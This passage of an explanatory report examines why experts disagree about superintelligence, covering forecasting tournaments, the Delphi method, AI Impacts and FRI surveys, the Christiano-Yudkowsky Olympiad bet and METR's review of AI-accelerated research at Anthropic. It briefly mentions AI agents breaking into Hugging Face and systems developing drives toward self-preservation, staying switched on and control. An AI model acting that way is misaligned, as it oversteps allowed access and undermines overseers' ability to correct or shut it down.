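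Distrust of long theoretical arguments made this worse, because the concerned group's case in 2023 consisted mostly of such arguments. Readers of FRI's summary argued about whether the distrust was fair. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, since the historical record favors the other side. Another accepted this but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a strong sign that this one is too. The reply has some force, but proven forecasters' disbelief is not a very reliable guide to what AI will do, since they gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad result that happened three years later.

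More time might have helped, but probably not much. Rodriguez and Harris report Karger's view that nothing suggests people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. The project doesn't rule out eventual agreement, and Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that even ideal reasoners can repeat the same estimates every round until the last, when they change. But the sceptics had 80 hours, a reading list and access to specialists, and their median moved by only 0.02 percentage points. If the arguments were going to persuade them gradually, it should have moved more.

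Weak incentives are harder to dismiss as an explanation for the disagreement. Participants in the 2023 project were paid by the hour, and nobody will be able to check their main forecasts for decades. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the earlier tournament looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more when a wrong forecast was less likely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others would be. Overestimating others' worry does look like bias, but the gap between short-run and long-run forecasts can be explained without it, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2045 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

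Finally, FRI chose people who disagreed. Its sceptics had already spent months hearing the arguments in a persuasion tournament and still gave forecasts below 1%. The small movement in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how undecided people would respond. Most of the sceptics were also generalists rather than AI researchers. A discussion between Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio would have fewer gaps in technical knowledge to fill and more professional pride at stake, and we can't tell from either project how it would go.

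Differing priors and distrust of long arguments seem to account for more of the disagreement than the other explanations do. The camps understood each other fairly well and agreed that powerful AI was coming, but their estimates of the danger still didn't converge. The way participants were selected probably made both obstacles more severe than they would be among experts in general.

### The Delphi method

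The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, stops experts from talking to each other directly. Each expert privately answers a questionnaire. An organizer then sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread, often with the reasons people gave. The experts answer again, and after a few rounds the organizer reports the final median as the group's view. Because nobody knows who said what, people can change their minds without embarrassment, and an eminent member has no more influence than anyone else.

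There is fairly good evidence that the Delphi method improves accuracy. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups did better than a simple average of independent answers in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. Compared with groups that met for ordinary discussion, they did better in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions with answers the researchers could look up, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to experts' forecasts about superintelligence.

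One explanation for the improvement is that people who know the answer tend to keep their estimates, while people who are guessing move theirs towards the middle, so the median shifts towards those who know. This requires people to have some idea of how much they know, as they usually do on a question about a country's population. On superintelligence they may not, and the people who keep their estimates might just be the most stubborn.

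A Delphi study can also produce agreement without anyone learning anything. Suppose five experts expect superintelligence in 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2100. The organizer reports the median of 2045, and each expert moves halfway towards it out of politeness. The range falls from 70 years to 35, and another round reduces it to 17.5. If the organizer had defined consensus beforehand as a range below 20 years, they would now report consensus, although nobody had offered a new fact or argument and the median hadn't moved.

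Real experts don't all behave like this, but final answers alone can't show how many did. A design that seeks convergence therefore measures it poorly unless the organizers add checks. They could ask a comparison group to answer again without seeing anyone else's answers, which would show how much people shift just from thinking twice. They could ask those who moved to give their reasons, and ask everyone again in private a few months later. They also need to report who dropped out, because a panel will look more united if dissenters get tired of explaining themselves and leave. They would also do better to stop when answers stop changing rather than when they agree, since a stable split is also a finding. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed a version called the policy Delphi, which aims to bring out the strongest opposing views instead of a single answer. This version is probably more useful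 for a dispute like the one over superintelligence.

### An AI mediator

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* that did bring people closer together. They built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it on small groups in Britain. Each member wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted several group statements and predicted how each member would rank them. The group then criticized the most promising draft, and the system revised it.

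Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also tended to end up less divided on the question. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

FRI's forecasters and the British groups had very different tasks, so the British result doesn't show that FRI needed a better mediator. The British groups discussed what the country should do, and members could endorse a statement that took account of their concerns without getting everything they wanted. Careful drafting could therefore help them agree. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 has a right answer, and a sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned participant at 20% can't both be well calibrated, however their joint statement is worded. Most of the British participants had also probably not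 spent years defending a position on the voting age.

An AI mediator might still help experts write something like the common-ground essay, by finding precautions that both sides would accept. FRI's sceptics and concerned participants could probably have agreed on a few. But Google DeepMind is one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, so experts arguing about whether anyone should build it would have good reason to ask for a different mediator.

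## What surveys show about the size and sources of the disagreement

Measuring how divided experts are in general requires questioning many of them, including those who would not volunteer for an eight-week discussion. A project with 22 hand-picked opponents can't do this. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and FRI now questions a standing panel of experts every month. Outsiders usually hear the results summarized as a single forecast year, which is a poor guide to how much the experts disagree.

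### Why a median isn't enough

If five experts expect superintelligence in 2028, 2030, 2045, 2080 and never, and another five expect it in 2043, 2044, 2045, 2046 and 2047, both groups have a median of 2045. The second group is close to a consensus, but in the first, one expert thinks governments have two years left to prepare and another thinks there is nothing to prepare for. Averaging the years wouldn't help, because "never" can't be included in an average. A report has to give the spread to show how the groups differ. The middle three forecasts cover 50 years in the first group and two years in the second.

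A series of medians is also a poor measure of whether experts are converging. If the first group talked for a month and then expected 2041, 2043, 2045, 2048 and 2050, their median would still be 2045, even though the discussion had brought their forecasts much closer together.

Medians can exaggerate change, too. People tend to give probabilities as round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a small shift brings the share answering 10% or more above half. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest AI Impacts survey, reports that researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But across all versions of the question, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had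 said 5% instead, the median would have stayed below 10%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. So opinion may have moved much less than the doubling suggests.

When people divide 100% among several outcomes, the median answers may not add up to 100%. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the median answers from 2,704 respondents were, in that order, 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%. The means do add up to 100%. The mean for "extremely good" was 23%, more than twice the median, because a minority of respondents were very hopeful.

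*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, shows how researchers rated the argument that AI will cause an intelligence explosion. Of the respondents, 12% thought it quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Because 38% chose one of the two extremes, reporting only the median, which falls on the border between "about even" and "unlikely", would hide how much they disagreed. These answers are ten years old and are weak evidence of opinion today.

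### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022 it contacted those who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it expanded to six publication venues. It has kept the main questions almost unchanged, so the survey rounds are fairly comparable.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
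|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts first gave the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059 and later corrected it.)

The fourth report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 1,198 more respondents. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

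In each round, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. It also tells them to think about feasibility rather than adoption, so surgery would count if machines could do it, even if society chose not to use them.

Each year in the table is when the respondents' average probability for the event reaches 50%, not the median of the dates they gave. Each respondent supplies three points, either by naming the years by which they think the event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely or by giving its probability at three fixed times. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through the three points to estimate that person's probability for every other year. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year.

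A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some fitted curves badly misrepresented respondents' answers. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. The combined forecast hardly changed, however, when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer.

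The choice of average matters far more. Suppose three researchers give the event chances of 2%, 10% and 90% by 2045. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%, and either could go in a headline. Averaging years instead of probabilities doesn't work, because a few respondents enter enormous numbers. In 2023 the mean answer for when full automation would be 50% likely was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very confident forecasts. For forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, it gives 1%, whereas the ordinary mean gives 5%. But many of the curves fitted to respondents' answers were practically at 0 or 1 in any given year, and a single one of those pulls the geometric mean to 0 or 1.

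Adamczewski ended up taking medians, though he wasn't very confident that this was better, and combined the HLMI answers with those on full automation. His version of the 2023 results gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Someone could therefore quote 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the experts' date from the same survey, with some justification for each.

He also measured the spread of opinion, which the earlier summaries had only illustrated with a random sample of curves. A quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For automation by 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. On full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, the answers formed two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so the average is far from almost everyone's answer. Answers about HLMI also varied widely, but they didn't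 form two clusters.

AI researchers don't seem to know how much they disagree with each other. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much".

### The gap between tasks and jobs

The raw answers also show a large gap between HLMI and full automation, so curve-fitting alone can't explain the 69 years between them. Among people who named years, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents can't explain the gap either. The gap has appeared in every round of the survey and was 56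 years in the most recent one.

The HLMI question assumes that science continues undisrupted. This could explain part of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if researchers thought a collapse of science very likely. The earlier questions about particular jobs are a more plausible explanation, because people also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computer and mathematical work, their own field, ahead of science and healthcare. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

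Grace and colleagues suspect from testing the questions that some people include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, and that others, despite the instructions, take full automation to mean that employers have actually replaced everyone. If the first suspicion is right, 2047 is too early for the event AI Impacts defined, and if the second is right, 2116 is too late. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents the HLMI question after the same questions about jobs.

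### A panel that answers every month

Each AI Impacts survey mostly reaches different people, so a change in the results could partly reflect who replied. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly. It started with 339 experts, including computer scientists, employees of AI companies, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

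The panel's organizers found that within-expert uncertainty and between-expert disagreement each account for about half the variation in its forecasts, which limits how much discussion could narrow them. Suppose each source alone would produce a standard deviation of 10 years. The pooled forecast a policymaker sees would then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years. If discussion brought all the experts to the same central date but made none of them surer of it, the standard deviation would fall to 10 years, a reduction of less than a third.

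The most recent figures on the timing of AGI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists. The dates assume that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

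Without that last condition, the experts' medians imply only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of agreed AGI by 2050. Experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 under the same condition. A straight line between the two dates puts the chance without the condition at 50% in about 2057. This figure is rough, because the median answers to different questions may not come from the same person. The typical expert also gave a 25% chance by 2039, but the spread of these dates describes one person's uncertainty, not how far apart the experts are.

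AGI as FRI defines it looks easier to build than HLMI, since it doesn't have to do physical work or cost less than people do. Yet the panel's date for it is eight years later than the date AI Impacts got for HLMI in December 2024. The panel includes many people who don't build AI, and a majority of them may take years to admit that AGI has arrived. It's hard to say how much of the difference either of these explains.

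The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't compare the 2050 date with an earlier one, but it did repeat a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact. It asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two averages halved in nine months without an organized debate.

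Of the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point, and the rest barely changed it. The superforecasters' rise is still striking, because in the 2022 persuasion tournament they were the ones who expected slow AI progress.

The survey closed two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026, and half a year before METR's autumn estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anyone who cites 2050 as current expert opinion should at least mention the survey's date.

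### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 replies. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Their answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that someone can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The averages for some of the statements show how the professions differed:

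| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The answers about existing methods suggest that part of the dispute over danger is about feasibility, because someone who thinks today's methods can't produce AGI has less reason to worry that it will be dangerous soon. Surprisingly, the last row shows that the people in industry were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, even though they thought others exaggerated the risks.

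The first column is weak evidence. Every average in it is a multiple of one-seventh, so it seems to be based on seven people. Most of the safety researchers also came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, with which Field was affiliated.

The two outlooks also overlap. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

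Field's most discussed finding concerns respondents' familiarity with the ideas behind worries about AI. A basic one is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with the 37% who claimed to know at least a little about it.) The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, while the most worried knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

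Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with the concepts. That makes sense if ignorance causes the lack of worry, but a correlation can't show that it does. People who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, while those who think it's science fiction don't bother. A third factor, such as a job that rewards people for studying the subject and taking it seriously, could also produce both the knowledge and the worry. Separating these explanations would require teaching the ideas to a random half of a large group of unconcerned researchers and comparing the two halves months later.

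FRI's project came closest to such a test. Its sceptics learned the case for concern thoroughly and still barely changed their views. This is evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of the disagreement, though few of the sceptics were AI researchers.

### Disagreement about what comes next

Experts can also agree about what AI will soon be able to do but disagree about the consequences. In 2025 METR ran a small pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI research would speed up several-fold within a few years. The AI experts thought this more likely than the superforecasters, although neither group expected it. The size of the difference means little with so few participants, but the question is useful because it separates forecasts of faster AI research from forecasts of any harm that might follow.

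Economists seem to disagree mostly about the later part of the chain. When researchers collected their forecasts in 2026, they found that economists differ more over the effects of capable AI than over its pace. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. An economist's growth forecast is roughly

expected growth = p × growth with capable AI + (1 − p) × growth without it

where p is the chance that capable AI arrives in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone expects 2% growth without it. Ines gives capable AI a 30% chance and thinks it would raise growth to 3%, so she forecasts 2.3%. Jonas agrees about the effect but gives it a 50% chance, and forecasts 2.5%. Kemal agrees with Ines about the chance but thinks growth would reach 12%, and forecasts 5%. If these three held a panel on AI timelines, Ines and Jonas would have plenty to argue about, and Ines and Kemal would find that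 they agreed. The biggest disagreement in the room would never come up.

The same thing may happen in debates about superintelligence, since FRI's two camps agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2100 but disagreed about when it would displace humans.

Decompositions like the economists' can't identify the source of a person's views. They divide differences in answers between the parts of the question the researchers chose to ask about. If economists who expect large effects do so because they have watched AI improve quickly, the two parts aren't really separate.

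### What researchers want

Researchers are divided on how fast they want AI to progress, which forecasts of when it will arrive don't measure. AI Impacts asks them what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. In the latest survey, according to Portfolio, 34% preferred faster progress, 29% the current pace and 34% slower progress. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% in 2023 to 9%.

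Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the most common objection to slowing down, that a less careful rival would get ahead. The 34% who answered "slower" would therefore not necessarily support a pause by only one company or one country.

Respondents agreed much more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety. When they rated possible problems over the next thirty years, 83% thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This is consistent with the 10% median, because a person can think extinction has a one in ten chance and still worry more often about deepfakes, which already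 exist.

Respondents to Field's survey could choose when people should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and Field found little consensus within or between the professions.

FRI asked its panel to predict AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years. Of the experts, 57.5% expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42% of the public. An expert who expects a positive effect could still want AI to arrive more slowly.

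### Who answered, and who didn't

Survey results depend on who counts as an expert. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups, which included people at conferences on AGI and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The conference-goers' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, and the most-cited authors' was 2050. The groups differed more about how soon superintelligence would follow. The most-cited authors gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years of human-level AI, while the median across all four groups was 75%. Selection may explain some of the disagreement, since people who attend conferences on AGI usually already take it seriously.

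AI Impacts avoids this problem by writing to everyone it can reach who published at certain venues. These people know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues point out that their expertise is in AI research, not in forecasting or in the politics and economics that will affect how AI develops. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a career in AI may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

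Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't reply. If 10% reply, and 51% of those put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, the share of all invited researchers who hold that view could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%. A more realistic worry is that concerned researchers are more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely, the true share would be about 34%.

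In *FAQ*, her defence of the survey's methods, Grace argues that such a bias is unlikely to be large. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so the questions on extinction drove few people away. AI Impacts paid respondents, which should have attracted people with no particular interest in the subject. Only about 10% said they had taken a special interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or very little gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%.

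Grace is defending her own survey, but the result of this last check is unlikely to be an accident, and it makes it implausible that a few committed activists produced the survey's result. It is weaker evidence that the survey captured the full spread of opinion. Sceptics who consider all such forecasts worthless may delete the email, and an informal poll that Grace mentions suggests that people who decline because of their opinions could be about a tenth of those who don't respond. If they would all have given tiny probabilities, the survey makes experts look somewhat less divided than they are. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner than others, so their underrepresentation would make the survey's forecast dates later.

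AI Impacts' surveys probably underrepresent staff at the leading AI companies, who work most closely with the most advanced systems. These companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. This could matter a lot because their staff see results before anyone else, and it could also matter because they earn their living from AI. The median expert on FRI's panel expects much less progress than the leaders of the top companies do, and outsiders can't easily tell whether those leaders are better informed or are talking up their products.

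Interviews with insiders can be biased too. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published videos of 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that safety staff are overrepresented, and that those who agreed to talk were mainly people with something to say. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the 12, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

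A salary could bias an employee's stated views in either direction. An employee might play down the danger to protect the company or play up the technology's power to impress investors, and someone who has resigned in protest may want to justify that decision. An anonymous survey that recorded each person's employer and access to unreleased models would show whether insiders as a group differ from everyone else, but not whether they differ because of what they have seen or because of who pays them.

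## How experts' views moved when new evidence arrived

New results can narrow a disagreement that argument has not, if the two sides roughly agree on what the results mean. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to set up a test of this kind in 2021.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Christiano had led OpenAI's work on alignment before founding the Alignment Research Center. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would overtake people. Christiano expected a visible run-up, in which the world economy would double over four years before it ever doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought AI might barely affect the economy until shortly before it became far more capable than any person.

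Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this on a chat server that autumn, and spent a lot of the time looking for something to bet on. Christiano expected most trends to continue smoothly and was willing to bet on almost any of them. Yudkowsky expected a break near the end, but didn't think his view implied that any particular trend would break earlier. Their theories differ mainly about the last year or two before superintelligence, so it is very hard to tell before then which is right.

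Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a small disagreement over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds and gave 8%, with 4% for solving the hardest problem. In early 2022 he wrote that if AI won gold, he would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, and would grant Yudkowsky one bit of credit.

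In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth, which was the hardest.

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so it was one bit of evidence and should have doubled the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. An onlooker who was undecided between the two should have moved from 50% to 67% in Yudkowsky's favour, and one who was 90% sure of Christiano's view should still have been 82% sure of it. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, so neither could claim to have predicted it. The medal shows that AI got better at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but not whether AI will improve suddenly at the end. Ten independent bets like this, all won by the same person, would have shifted the odds by a factor of about a thousand, but the two men had agreed on only one bet.

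Christiano's timelines have since become much shorter, but his general picture hasn't changed much. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz remarks that apart from the timing, it is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. The events of 2026 don't clearly favour either Christiano's theory or Yudkowsky's. A year in which AI visibly speeds up research looks like Christiano's run-up, but superintelligence a few months later would look more like Yudkowsky's jump.

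### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, checked a larger set of forecasts in October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself had expected. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025.

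| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
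| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Surveyed researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He himself had given only a 7% chance of AI solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He attributes some of his misses to assuming that progress might return to its slower pre-2024 pace, and to misreading benchmark scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise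 very fast.

The panel's questions are the best part of this evidence because forecasters answered them before anyone knew the results. Todd's figures are weaker evidence. In March 2025 he published some figures for where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026, and he now counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow, but he never meant them as formal forecasts. His verdict on company leaders is weaker still. He says that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well, but that rule was easy to find once the results were known, and a prediction that takes three times as long as promised may be more than "a little" too optimistic.

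Choosing questions after the fact can also change which forecasters look most accurate. AI has done very well on benchmarks and revenue, but Todd mentions that most forecasters, himself included, rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone who scored only questions about GDP and employment would conclude that forecasters had understood AI well. On the full set of questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Like the scores on the tournament's AI questions, the scores in the table also aren't independent of each other.

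Todd's formal record covers only five results. Three fell within the ranges he had given, and AI easily beat the other two ranges. If each range was meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence comes from how many different people missed in the same direction. This suggests that those who expected slow progress in mathematics and coding should now expect faster progress, but it doesn't show how much progress in those fields matters for superintelligence.

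### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence that moved forecasts most in 2026 came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

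METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. Its main measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

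METR's more cautious overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR said this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

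METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI, but this figure came from informal polls and interviews. It is also far larger than the increase in the rate of progress. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and even a researcher who writes code instantly has to wait for experiments to run.

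Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence it found most informative for its conclusions about risk had been removed. METR reported no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious gap because people disagree most about whether acceleration will continue.

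Anthropic said the redacted details could help other companies go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought they were right. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis. The company's explanation is plausible, though McCandlish admitted that protecting commercial secrets was also part of the reason.

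One disclosure shows why outside review helped. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

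### The forecasts that followed

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts with much earlier dates. In December 2025, as The Independent reported, the group had pushed its dates back. Daniel Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034. The group then moved its dates slightly earlier in August 2026.

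Lifland and colleagues began by working out how much of the acceleration AI itself had caused. They put progress at 1.7 times the historical rate because of AI, which is roughly what you get by taking 80% of the 0.9 that METR measured above the old rate:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. So the group kept only its model's simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about as much as METR's figures implied. In half of these, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff, arrived by February 2027. The date was later when the group also required the futures to match a much smaller speed-up in May.

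Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, another extended what staff said about their productivity, and a third used Anthropic's record of the share of its research that AI was doing. Their agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because they rely heavily on data from the same company.

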